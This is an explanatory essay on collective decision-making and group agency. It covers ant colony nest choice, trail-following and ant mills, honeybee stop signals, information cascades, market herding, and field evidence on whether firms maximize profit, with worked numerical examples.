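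Chan and colleagues gave ten colonies of *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, each with 14 to 35 workers, six choices between two nests. Earlier studies had shown that these ants prefer dark, tall cavities with narrow entrances, so the researchers could predict which nest the colonies would prefer. Colonies chose that nest more often when the two differed in three features rather than one, and in two of the tests they almost always chose the darker nest. But when only height differed, they tended to choose the shorter cavity, contrary to the earlier studies. A ranking inferred from some colonies' choices therefore only partly predicted other colonies' choices. In one trial, a colony split between the two nests and never reunited, so it made no collective choice.

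### Adding a worse option

A consistent chooser should not change its mind about two options when a third, worse than both, is added. Suppose a diner chooses soup half the time and salad half the time. The restaurant then adds a smaller salad at the same price, and he starts choosing the large salad 70 per cent of the time. Researchers call the small salad a decoy. His choices break a rule called regularity, under which adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. No fixed set of utilities for soup and salad would produce this shift. Honeybees and hummingbirds make similar errors when they choose between sources of nectar, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*.

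Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested whether decoys changed the nest choices of 26 colonies of *T. curvispinosus*. Nest A was dark but had a wide entrance, which is harder to defend, and nest B was bright but had a narrow one. The colonies split about evenly between them. The researchers then added inferior nests, such as one that resembled B but was even brighter. These decoys had no effect on the colonies' choices between A and B.

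With only 26 colonies, the experiment could have missed a small effect. If colonies choose each nest half the time, chance will often produce a split as uneven as 16 to 10. The decoys might also have been too weak to mislead any ant.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011) made the second possibility less likely in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*. They gave the same choice to isolated *Temnothorax* ants and to whole colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests depending on which decoy they had experienced, but the colonies' preferences stayed the same with or without the decoy.

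The likely reason is that an ant in a colony usually sees only one site and so can't make a misleading comparison, while a lone ant has to visit them all. Lone ants also cope badly with many options. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) reports an experiment in which isolated workers of *Temnothorax rugatulus* became much worse at choosing a good nest when the options went from one good and one poor to four of each. Whole colonies did equally well in both cases.

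Computer simulations suggest that colonies can resist decoys even if their members follow very simple rules. In *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, adding a worse third option changed the choices of some units but not that of the group. However, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, argue that groups which rely on positive feedback, where each choice makes the same choice more likely, will always seem irrational under some conditions. The feedback strength most likely to lead a group to the best option depends on the number of options, so a group whose feedback suits two options may change its preference when it faces five. If this argument is right, colonies may not resist decoys in every set of options.

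### When one ant does better than the colony

Positive feedback helps colonies with some choices and harms them with others. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in which lone *Temnothorax* ants and whole colonies chose between a better and a worse nest. Colonies chose the better nest more often than lone ants did when the difference in quality was small, but less often when it was large.

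In the researchers' mathematical model, feedback produces both results. Over many recruitment trips, a slight difference in quality grows into a large difference in the number of ants at each nest, so the colony detects a difference that one ant would miss. But if the first few scouts accept the poor nest, the same feedback can fill it before the colony has properly explored the good one. A lone ant that has seen both nests has no other ants to follow and can easily tell the nests apart.

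Colonies also seem to spend their time sensibly when choosing a nest. A chooser loses little by picking the worse of two similar nests, so a rational one should decide quickly between them. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* found that lone *Temnothorax albipennis* ants took longer when the nests were similar, as people do with similar options, but colonies did not.

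### The double bridge

Trails show more clearly how feedback can trap a colony. In double-bridge experiments, ants lay scent as they cross a two-branched bridge between their nest and food. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) studied how ants come to use the shorter branch, where scent builds up first because round trips are quicker.

A simple rule describes each ant's choice. If A and B are the numbers of earlier passages on the two branches, then:

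chance of taking branch A = (k + A)ⁿ ÷ ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

The number k measures how much scent it takes to influence an ant. When k is large, the first few passages make little difference. The number n measures how sharply ants respond to a difference in scent. If n is 1, the chance is proportional to k plus the number of passages, and if n is higher, the stronger trail attracts more than its share. Suppose k is 20 and n is 2:

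| Passages on A | Passages on B | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 69% |
| 50 | 0 | 92% |
| 200 | 0 | 99.2% |

For example, after ten passages on A, the chance is 30² ÷ (30² + 20²) = 900 ÷ 1,300, or 69 per cent.

Suppose that A is the long branch, and that the experimenter opens the short one only after 200 ants have crossed. The next ant has a 0.8 per cent chance of taking the short branch, and the chance falls each time another ant takes the long one. If we ignore the scent left by the few ants that take the short branch, the chances for all later ants add up to about 1.8, so we would expect fewer than two ants to take it even if the colony foraged for ever. If n were 1, the next ant's chance would be 8 per cent, and ants would keep trying the short branch often enough to build up a trail there.

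When a short branch opened after an Argentine ant colony had formed a trail on a long one, the colony stayed on the long branch. A rule of following scent explains this better than a goal of finding the shortest route does.

A colony may also need a minimum size before its use of trails counts as a choice. *The Trail Less Traveled* simulated ants that could not tell apart trails with similar amounts of scent. Below a certain number of foragers, colonies favored one trail no more than if the ants had not recruited each other. Above that number, they concentrated on one trail. The worse the ants were at telling trails apart, the more foragers the colony needed.

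### Colonies that change course

Colonies choosing a nest are better at correcting themselves. *Can ant colonies choose a far-and-away better nest* offered colonies of *T. albipennis* a poor nest nearby and a good one further away in the same direction. The colonies moved to the better nest even when it was nine times as far away. Most often, they started to move into both nests and then redirected all their traffic to the better one. Chan and colleagues relied on this flexibility to reset their experiment. After a colony moved into a bright nest, they placed its dark home nest beside the bright one, and the colony moved back once it found its old home.

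Experience can also change how much weight a colony gives to different features. Lab Online's *Ants can change their priorities while househunting* reports that Sasaki and Pratt offered *T. rugatulus* colonies a choice between a nest with a small entrance and a bright interior and one with a large entrance and a dark interior. They then gave the colonies a series of choices in which only one of these features varied, and repeated the original test. According to Chan and colleagues, colonies came to rely more on the feature that had varied.

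Sanabria, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Reversal Learning in Ant Colonies*, tested whether colonies could unlearn an association. They trained 20 colonies of *T. rugatulus* in a box with two corridors, each marked by coloured LEGO bricks and a textured floor. One set of markings always indicated food, whichever corridor it was in. After 25 sessions, most of the ants outside the nest went to the correct corridor even when it held no food. The researchers then paired food with the other set of markings for the 14 colonies that were still active. After five more sessions, the ants divided about evenly between the corridors, and after ten, they favoured the new markings. They still favoured them five days after training stopped, but not ten days after.

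This is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, since the experimenter changed what the markings predicted and the colony's behaviour changed to match. But Sanabria and colleagues point out that their experiment can't show whether the colony learned anything beyond what its individual ants learned. If each ant learned the markings for itself, the adaptation belongs to the individual ants. Researchers could find out by training ants alone and testing them together, or the reverse.

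The same experiment bears on List's requirement that an agent have separate states for what it believes and what it wants. The researchers restricted the colonies' food for two weeks beforehand because hungry colonies forage more, and they suggested that six colonies stopped sending out enough ants because they were full. If so, hunger would change how much a colony forages without changing which markings it associates with food. That would be a simple separation of motive from information, though the researchers did not vary hunger to test it.

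### Honeybees and the stop signal

When honeybees need a new home, a swarm leaves the hive and its scouts search for cavities. A scout that likes a cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, which tells other bees where the cavity is. Scouts may dance for several sites at the same time, and the swarm has to settle on one before it flies there.

Dances alone could leave the swarm evenly divided between two good sites. Bees can also give a stop signal, which makes a dancer pause briefly. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains that a single signal seldom ends a dance, but many together reduce recruitment. Foragers use the signal against dances for feeding sites where they were attacked or conditions have worsened. In 2012, the biologist Thomas Seeley and colleagues reported that scouts in swarms looking for a home direct the signal mainly at bees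 dancing for a rival site.

Bees can break a near tie by silencing dancers for the rival site. Suppose 21 bees are dancing for an oak and 20 for an elm, and that in each round every ten dancers for one site silence one dancer for the other. The oak loses 2 dancers and the elm loses 2.1, so the gap grows from 1 to 1.1. Each round, the gap grows by a tenth while the total number of dancers falls by a tenth. After ten rounds, the oak has about 8.4 dancers and the elm about 5.9. In a real swarm, new recruits would join the dance for the leading site and widen the gap faster.

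A common model of choice in the brain has the same structure. Two groups of neurons gather evidence for two options, each group suppresses the other, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* notes the apparent similarity between interactions among neurons and interactions among animals in groups. This supports the idea that a swarm has a decision procedure, which a market of separate traders lacks. But the similarity concerns one small circuit, and according to *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017), even the most complex collective circuits known in insects are simple compared with the neural circuits that a single ant uses to find her way home.

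Inhibition can also help a colony revise its choices. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* modelled colonies choosing between two feeders whose quality changed. In one version, any two foragers that met could stop each other, and in another, only foragers from different feeders could. The form of inhibition strongly affected how well the colony adapted. The Argentine ants' choice rule has no term for inhibition, which is one reason a trail can persist after it stops being useful.

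### Carrying a load together

Longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*) work together to carry food much larger than themselves. *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) describes how they steer. An ant that has just taken hold knows where the nest is and acts as a temporary leader. After about ten seconds, she aligns with the direction in which the load is already moving, and pulls if she is at the front or lifts if she is at the back. New ants keep replacing those that let go, bringing fresh information about where the nest is.

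The paper calls the ants and their load a "single effective agent" in the physicist's sense, meaning that a few equations for one self-propelled particle describe the load's path, whether or not anything has a goal.

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and people versions of the same puzzle, which was to manoeuvre an awkward load through a maze. The people pulled on handles fitted with force meters, to imitate the way ants hold a load. Few lone ants solved the puzzle and large groups did best, according to Marco Giancotti's notes on the paper. Nautilus reports that people did better alone than in groups, and that one person found the puzzle easier than a large group of ants did. According to the researchers' own summary, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, a group of people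 who could communicate did about as well as its average member.

Dreyer and colleagues attribute the ants' success to a collective memory that keeps the load moving in one direction and so prevents the group from repeating mistakes. This memory could come from the ants' habit of aligning with the load's motion, since the direction persists while individual ants come and go. The same habit can lead a group into a dead end. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the research, told CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, that single ants who know the way then free the group. The colony's performance therefore depends on what its members know as well as how they combine their efforts.

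### What consistent choice shows

In the decoy experiments, colonies made consistent choices even though their members did not when choosing alone. This is the reverse of List and Pettit's example, in which each judge was consistent but the majority votes were not.

A colony with a fixed utility function must pass the decoy test, because the utilities it assigns to nests A and B can't depend on whether nest C is available. But passing is weak evidence of agency. A colony can pass if each ant accepts or rejects a single site, without anything in the colony comparing the options. An Argentine ant colony stuck on the long branch would probably pass too. If the experimenter added an even longer third branch, almost no ants would try it, and the colony would keep using its current branch. Its choices would be consistent even though its ants were walking further than they needed to.

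The trail also acts as a kind of hidden state. Two colonies with the same ants, the same bridge and the same food can use different branches because one had already laid a trail on the long branch before the short one opened. An observer who sees only the options would have to say the two colonies have different preferences, just as one market's preferences seem to change when wealth moves between its traders.

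Experiments in which the environment changes are better evidence about agency. These experiments suggest that colonies choosing a nest are closer to being agents than colonies following a strong trail, because they redirect their traffic when they find something better. Whether colonies of the same kind of insect count as agents can therefore depend on what they are doing.

### Why colonies differ from markets

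Feinerman explains the ants' cooperation by kinship. All the ants in a nest are sisters with common interests, he says in a report by SciTechDaily. In ants and bees, a male develops from an unfertilised egg and passes all his genes to every daughter. Two workers with the same parents therefore share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half of those they got from their mother:

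0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

A worker would share only half her genes with a daughter, so she can spread more of her genes by helping her mother raise new queens than by reproducing. But this depends on how many males her mother mated with. If two males father equal numbers of workers, the average share of genes between sisters falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Honeybee queens often mate with ten or more males, which lowers the average to about 0.3. Swarms still choose homes together, so close kinship can't be the whole explanation.

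Selection between colonies is another reason. Sanabria and colleagues note that the members' fitness depends largely or entirely on their colony's success, which lets natural selection favour cooperative traits. Suppose scouts recruit according to site quality in half of all colonies and equally for any site in the other half. If 60 per cent of the first kind and 40 per cent of the second survive each generation, and all survivors leave the same number of daughter colonies, the first kind makes up 88 per cent of colonies after five generations, even if no ant cares about the colony.

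A scout also has little to gain by recruiting for a bad site, because she will live in whichever nest the colony chooses, whereas a trader who sells bad flour keeps the money. When traders bet on different forecasts, the winners become richer and have more influence on later prices, but a scout whose site wins owns no more than before. Ants therefore have no close equivalent to the shifts in wealth that keep a market from having one fixed set of preferences. Workers can still have conflicting interests, as when they lay eggs of their own.

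Natural selection favours rules that worked well enough in the conditions earlier colonies met, so it doesn't guarantee a good choice every time. Those colonies may rarely have met a short branch that opened after the trail had formed.

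## Ant mills, information cascades and herding

Army ant colonies can have 200,000 foragers, which hunt and travel in columns. The ants are nearly blind, so each one finds her way by the scent on the ground and by touching the ants around her. Sometimes a column meets its own trail, and the ants march in a circle, called an ant mill, often until they die. People who copy one another can also all make the same mistake. These failures matter to the question of agency because an observer has to decide whether a group that fails so badly was pursuing a goal at all.

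### Marching in a circle

The American naturalist William Beebe described a very large mill in 1921. An army ant colony had camped beside an outhouse at his research station in British Guiana, and his party killed about three quarters of it with chemicals. Early the next morning, he saw a broad column of ants on the move and traced it in a closed loop from the outhouse down to the river, through undergrowth and a hollow log, and back to the outhouse.

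The loop was 1,200 feet round and in places six ants wide. Most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as if moving to a new home. Beebe timed them at 2 to 2¾ inches a second and put a full lap at about two and a half hours, though his own speeds imply one and a half to two hours. Heavy rain at noon thinned the column until it almost disappeared, but the ants closed the loop again when the sun came out. They were still marching at midnight. By the second morning, many had slowed down and dropped their loads. Then one exhausted ant strayed from the circle along the beach and confused the line behind her. Several others followed her scent, and the remnant of the army went off into the jungle. Beebe did not find out whether it survived.

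Schneirla (1944), in *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, analysed a mill in another army ant species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. He compared it with circular trails in caterpillars, milling in schools of fish, and a laboratory case recorded by Wheeler, the biologist who described the ant colony as an organism. Beebe's ants escaped, but Delsuc (2003), in *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History*, describes ants running in a densely packed circle until they all die of exhaustion.

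### How the loop closes

In Delsuc's account, a mill starts when something disturbs the scent connecting a group of foragers to the main column. Suppose twenty ants lose the column this way. The first has no trail to follow, so she wanders, and the others follow her, laying scent as they go. If she crosses the trail her own group has just laid, she follows it, as she would any trail. She is then walking behind the last ant, and the loop has closed. She has no sign of this, because the ground smells of nestmates and there is always another ant in front.

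Schneirla described a second way that ant mills can form. Heavy rain makes the ants huddle in a small area. When it stops, the ants at the edge move first, and because they keep touching the huddle, they walk round it. They leave a circular trail, and the rest follow it.

Once a loop exists, the ants walking it strengthen it. On a loop 10 feet round, an ant that walks 2.5 inches a second completes a lap in 48 seconds, so a thousand ants pass each point about 21 times a second, or 1,250 times in a minute. After that minute, under the trail choice rule for Argentine ants and with the same illustrative numbers as before, an ant that reaches an unmarked side path has about 1 chance in 4,000 of taking it.

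The ants also have to move in the same direction. Couzin and Franks (2002), in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, used a model to show that the movement rules of individual ants on a trail can lead to a collective choice of direction. They developed the model alongside measurements of *Eciton burchelli*, the species Beebe had watched. Delsuc draws on their work to explain mills. The ants first move in disorder, until by chance one direction becomes dominant. On this account, a mill depends largely on direct contact between ants, which may be why an hour of rain did not end Beebe's mill.

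### Why ants keep a rule that can kill them

The rules that produce mills normally serve the colony well. Couzin and Franks report that an *Eciton burchelli* colony can transport more than 3,000 prey items an hour. Its ants form separate traffic lanes that minimise congestion, without any ant directing them. Princeton University's *The ants go marching* (2003) describes three lanes that allow the maximum possible flow.

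Following one path can make a search inefficient even when no mill forms. *Directional raids by army ants as an adaption to patchily distributed food* notes that the search front of a raid can be as short as a tenth of the column's length, so most foragers run along a path that others have already searched and contribute almost nothing to the search. The paper's simulation model treats such raids as an adaptation to food that occurs in patches, where a large force needs to arrive together.

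Trail-following can persist even though it sometimes leads ants into deadly mills. Suppose mills kill 1,000 of a colony's 200,000 foragers twice a year, or 1 per cent a year. If following trails brings in 5 per cent more food than hunting alone, colonies that follow trails will still tend to leave more daughter colonies. A mutation that made ants abandon well-marked trails would prevent mills, but it would also break up useful columns.

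Delsuc adds a historical explanation for mills. Evidence from genes and anatomy had suggested that all army ants inherited their way of life from one ancestor in the age of the dinosaurs, and no known species had lost any part of it. Mills would then be a side effect of a set of traits that army ants have always kept together. More recent work weakens the idea of a single origin. According to *Independent evolution of a living bridge*, New World and Old World army ants evolved group foraging and a nomadic life separately. If selection did produce these traits twice, their usefulness explains their persistence better than shared ancestry does.

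### Copying that makes sense for each person

A post on the New Statesman site compared an ant mill to the hunt for the Boston marathon bombers on Reddit. Thousands of users with no objective check on their theories followed one another in circles, although the harm fell on the people they suspected. The comparison fits the result better than the cause, because an ant follows a trail whatever else she knows, while people can end up copying one another even when each weighs the evidence correctly.

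*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, explains information cascades, in which people rationally copy their predecessors and ignore their own evidence.

Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Beforehand, each is equally likely to be better. Each person has a private tip that is right with probability 2/3, and can see earlier people's choices but not their tips. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose A is in fact better.

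The first person follows her tip. If the second person's tip agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two tips cancel out and he tosses a coin.

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) | 5/9 |
| Both choose B | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) | 2/9 |
| They choose differently | 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 | 2/9 |

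If both chose A, the third person should choose A whatever her tip. The first choice reveals a tip for A, which makes the odds 2 to 1 in A's favour. The second choice is weaker evidence, because it may have been decided by a coin toss. It has probability 5/6 if A is better and 2/3 if B is better, so it multiplies the odds by 5/4 and brings them to 2.5 to 1. A tip for B halves them to 1.25 to 1, which still favours A. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's choice, because he knows she would have chosen A in any case. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

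If the first two people chose differently, their tips must have disagreed, so the tips cancel out and the third person starts afresh. Until a cascade forms, each pair has a 2/9 chance of choosing differently, so the chance that no cascade has formed after ten people is (2/9)⁵, or about 0.05 per cent. Each pair has a 5/9 chance of starting a correct cascade and a 2/9 chance of starting a wrong one, so in the long run 5/7 of cascades, or about 71 per cent, are correct. The thousandth person therefore does only slightly better than the first, who was right 67 per cent of the time with nobody to copy.

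The group as a whole had far better evidence. If 101 people wrote down their tips and took a majority vote, they would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In the cascade, nearly all of this evidence goes unused, even though everyone reasons correctly.

How people choose when their evidence is balanced affects how often cascades are correct. If they follow their own tip instead of tossing a coin, the first two people both choose A with probability 4/9 and both choose B with probability 1/9, so 80 per cent of cascades are correct.

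Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In his example, people start out thinking that restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better than restaurant B. Of 100 people, 99 have tips for B, but the one with a tip for A chooses first. The second person sees that choice, which cancels out his own tip for B, so he follows the slight initial preference and chooses A. Everyone else does the same, and all 100 eat at A even though almost all the evidence favours B.

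Cascades are easy to break, as Bikhchandani and his co-authors stressed. The odds in favour of A stay at 2.5 to 1 however many people join. If someone publicly announces a reliable tip for B, the odds fall to 1.25 to 1. The next person with a private tip for B then has odds of 0.625 to 1 and chooses B, breaking the cascade.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one containing two "a" balls and one "b" ball, and the other containing one "a" ball and two "b" balls. They chose an urn at random, and each subject in turn privately drew a ball from it, put it back and announced a guess about which urn it was. Each draw pointed to the correct urn with probability 2/3. Subjects earned money for correct guesses, so they had little reason to conform for its own sake. Cascades formed in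 87 of the 122 rounds in which the earlier guesses made them possible, and in some of these the subjects settled on the wrong urn.

Their sequences were only six people long. Jacob Goeree, Thomas Palfrey and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007) and found that cascades were less stable, repeatedly forming, collapsing and forming again. When a new cascade favoured the other option, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

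Their explanation is that people make errors, and make more of them when they have less to lose. Someone whose ball contradicts the cascade loses less by leaving it. Suppose such people leave 20 per cent of the time, and people whose ball agrees with the cascade leave 5 per cent of the time. If the cascade is wrong, two thirds of people have balls that contradict it, so the chance that the next person leaves is 2/3 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.05 = 15 per cent. If the cascade is right, the chance is 10 per cent. Departures are therefore evidence against the cascade, and people later in the line can use that evidence. In this respect, a group of people who sometimes make errors learns more than the perfectly rational group in the original model.

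### Why a moving price is different from a trail

A cascade among diners might never start if restaurants charged more as each diner walked in, but they do not usually do so. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky made this point about financial markets, where prices adjust as people trade, in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998).

Suppose people trade a share that pays $1 if A is the better restaurant and nothing otherwise. A dealer sets the price equal to the probability that A is better, given all the trades so far. If each person buys on a tip for A and sells on a tip for B, two purchases give:

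| Purchases so far | Price | Value to someone with a tip for A | Value to someone with a tip for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| One | $0.67 | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| Two | $0.80 | $0.89 | $0.67 |

A third person with a tip for B still thinks that A is probably better, just as the third diner did. But the share costs $0.80 and is worth only $0.67 to her, so she sells. Her trade reveals her tip, and the price falls. Since the price already contains what earlier traders knew, each person's own tip always decides whether she should buy or sell, and the market eventually uses all the tips. (A real dealer also needs a gap between buying and selling prices to avoid losing money to better-informed customers.)

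Avery and Zemsky also showed that this protection can fail when traders are unsure whether there is any news, or how well informed the others are. The dealer may then adjust the price too slowly, and a trader may take a rise as a sign that others know something and buy against her own tip.

Two experiments published in 2005 tested the simple case. In *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had subjects trade in sequence with a market maker who changed the price after each trade. Subjects rarely herded, as the theory predicts, but cascades formed when the price was fixed. Some subjects still ignored their information by refusing to trade. Mathias Drehmann, Jörg Oechssler and Andreas Roider ran *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* on the internet with more than 6,000 people, including 267 consultants from an international firm.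 A flexible price again prevented herding, but many subjects traded against the trend, which distorted prices so much that they still reflected the subjects' information poorly.

Prices and scent trails both let earlier members of a group influence later ones, but in opposite directions. Each ant that takes a trail makes it more attractive to the next ant, while each purchase raises the share's price and makes it less attractive to the next buyer. A flexible price therefore protects a market against the simplest kind of cascade, and an ant trail has no such protection. The market's protection comes from the rules of trade, as does the near-perfect efficiency of Gode and Sunder's random traders, so it's weak evidence that the market has goals.

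### Is the mill itself an optimizing system?

Under Flint's definition, a system must tend towards a small set of states from many starting points, and keep doing so when disturbed. Beebe's mill seems to fit, since ants near the loop joined it, and the loop filled again after rain had almost emptied it. Its target would be ants marching in a closed column, and its basin would include a wide range of more scattered arrangements.

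The colony also fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system, because it grows to maturity and then splits into daughter colonies. The same ants can therefore belong to two optimizing systems with conflicting targets, and when the mill reaches its target, it keeps the colony from reaching its own. This is consistent with Flint's definition, which does not require an optimizing system to benefit its parts. But because the targets can conflict, finding an optimizing system in a group is not enough to identify the group's goal.

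A mill may even be useful to the animals in it. *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* studied *Symsagittifera roscoffensis*, a marine worm that gathers in dense films on the sand to catch sunlight. The paper proposes that worms join a mill from the outside and move inwards to avoid newcomers, until the centre fills and stops moving. The mill would then gather scattered worms into a film. An ant mill and a worm mill look much alike, so an observer cannot tell from a loop's shape and stability whether it serves a goal, and needs to know what happens to the animals afterwards.

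An information cascade is a weaker case. It also tends to persist, and in the original model nobody ever leaves it, but a single public announcement can end it. Whether it counts as robust depends on which disturbances the observer considers.

### No agent, or an agent making a mistake?

An ant mill does not by itself show that there was never a collective agent, only ants following rules, because people also fail in systematic ways without ceasing to be agents. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Most people see one line as longer, even after measuring both. Nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about length. Beebe took a similar view of his ants, writing of a spirit of the army that normally guided it but was helpless in the mill.

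The comparison with illusions is less favourable to the colony than it looks, because people can correct for an illusion. Someone who has measured the lines still sees a difference, but she can use the measurement to cut a shelf to the right length, so one process corrects an error in another. Neither an ant that has walked past the same hollow log fifteen times nor its column appears to have a second process that registers the repetition.

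One test of a supposed belief is whether it helps us predict what happens next. If a woman walks to a pharmacy that closed last week because she believes it's open, we can predict that she'll turn back when she sees the shutters. In the ant mill, attributing a belief to the army adds nothing to the rule "follow the trail". If the army had believed its trail led to a new nest, we would expect it to give up after a lap or two without reaching one. The ants kept going for more than a day, as we would predict from the rule alone.

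The ant that broke the circle in Beebe's mill was already exhausted, so the escape does not show whether the ants detected their lack of progress. No one seems to have done an experiment that could separate fatigue from detection, in which some ants march on a loop and others on an equally long path that does not repeat. If ants stray equally often on both, fatigue explains the escape. If they stray more often on the loop, and do so before they tire, something in the group is responding to the lack of progress.

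The Argentine ants made a milder error when they stayed on a long branch after a short one opened, and they failed to correct it. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000) explain in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* that the scent fades too slowly for the colony to switch. Computer scientists who copy ants for routing solve this problem by making their artificial scent evaporate faster than real scent does. This works, but it was the programmers who noticed and fixed the error, which supports Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that the agent may be a system together with its designers.

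It also matters whether the whole colony failed or only part of it. The ants in Delsuc's account have lost touch with their colony, so their circling tells us little about whether the colony is an agent, just as the twitching of a severed tail tells us little about whether the lizard is one. A colony that loses a few hundred foragers to a mill and sends out new raids the next day may be coping well. Beebe's mill is stronger evidence against the colony's being an agent because it seems to have included most of the survivors. But his party had just killed three quarters of the colony, and a person with a severe head injury may also walk in circles, so the mill may tell us little about an intact colony.

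Human cascades raise a different problem, because it isn't clear that the group has made an error. In Banerjee's example, there were 99 tips for B, but no person or record ever combined them. If the group's belief is whatever its members' choices reveal, the evidence it holds slightly favours A, and choosing A is sensible. Calling the outcome a mistake by the group assumes that the group knew what its members knew separately. By contrast, a court that derives its verdict from votes on the premises has at least combined its judges' views.

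The self-correcting cascades in Goeree and colleagues' experiments therefore give only limited support to the idea of a group agent. The line of participants did move from wrong answers to right ones, which an ant mill does not reliably do. But the correction came from individuals with contrary evidence, each trying to win her own prize, and the line had no way to check whether its earlier answers were right.

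Better evidence of agency would be a group that changed its own procedure because it had noticed its members copying one another. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, directs judges in capital cases to give their opinions starting with the most junior, which keeps junior judges from deferring to their seniors. A committee that finds its members copying the first speaker can switch to secret ballots. Such a group treats its way of deciding as something that can go wrong and be corrected, like a person who has learned to measure a line before trusting her eyes. Diners who choose restaurants one by one don't meet to agree on such a change, though a guidebook publisher could make it for them by collecting everyone's opinions before printing any.

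## Field evidence on whether firms and bureaucracies pursue goals

Most firms that researchers have studied closely seem to pursue profit, but many do it badly, and some miss the same gains for years. When economists know a firm's costs and how its customers respond to price, they can calculate the most profitable choice and compare it with what the firm did.

### One price for every store

In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) used scanner records of sales to study prices at American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in every store, although some stores had much richer customers than others. They estimate that the median chain earned about $16 million less profit a year than it would have by pricing each store separately.

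A chain can lose little profit by charging the same price everywhere. Suppose the bakery chain has shops in two towns, and its best price is $3.00 a loaf in one and $2.50 in the other, where customers are more sensitive to price. Charging each town its best price earns $272.50 a day. The best single price is about $2.72, which earns $266.94, or 2 per cent less. A manager might accept that loss to avoid running two price lists or annoying customers who notice the difference. In conversations with DellaVigna and Gentzkow, people in the industry often mentioned inertia and worries about brand image as reasons for charging a single price.

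Differences in average prices between chains, by contrast, were broadly consistent with profit maximization. Assuming that a chain seeks profit therefore helps predict which chains are expensive, but not which of a chain's stores are. Kim and Navarrete (2026) add in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?* that uniform pricing varies across products within food categories, so "one price everywhere" does not fully describe the chains either.

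### Bidding to sell electricity in Texas

Texas opened a wholesale electricity market in 2001. Firms sell most of their power through contracts, and an hourly auction supplies the last 2 to 5 per cent, for instance when an afternoon is hotter than expected. Each firm lists how much it will generate at various prices. The grid operator finds the price at which supply meets demand and pays that price to every firm whose offer it accepts. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) uses data on each firm's costs and bids to calculate its most profitable response to its rivals.

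Suppose a firm can generate power for $20 a megawatt-hour, and would sell 100 megawatt-hours at $30 but 10 fewer for each dollar it adds to the price. At $30 it earns 100 × $10 = $1,000, its maximum profit. At $38 it sells only 20 and earns 20 × $18 = $360. The grid operator then has to buy the other 80 from plants that may cost more to run, so the firm's mistake may also waste fuel.

Many real bids had this fault. The table covers the market's first year and a half. A firm that sold only enough to meet its contracts would score 0 per cent, and one that always made its best response would score 100 per cent.

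| Firm | Share of potential profit achieved | Average amount traded (megawatts) | Most profitable amount (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 79% | 431 | 507 |
| City of Bryan | 45% | 30 | 56 |
| TXU | 39% | 133 | 441 |
| Calpine | 37% | 102 | 408 |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 6% | 12 | 396 |
| Tenaska Frontier Partners | 5% | 7 | 144 |

The firms could have earned more using only public information. The grid operator published the combined bids two days after each auction, and Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated what each firm would have earned by making its best response to the bids from three days earlier. TXU would have achieved 96.7 per cent of its potential profit instead of 39 per cent, and every firm except Reliant would have gained significantly.

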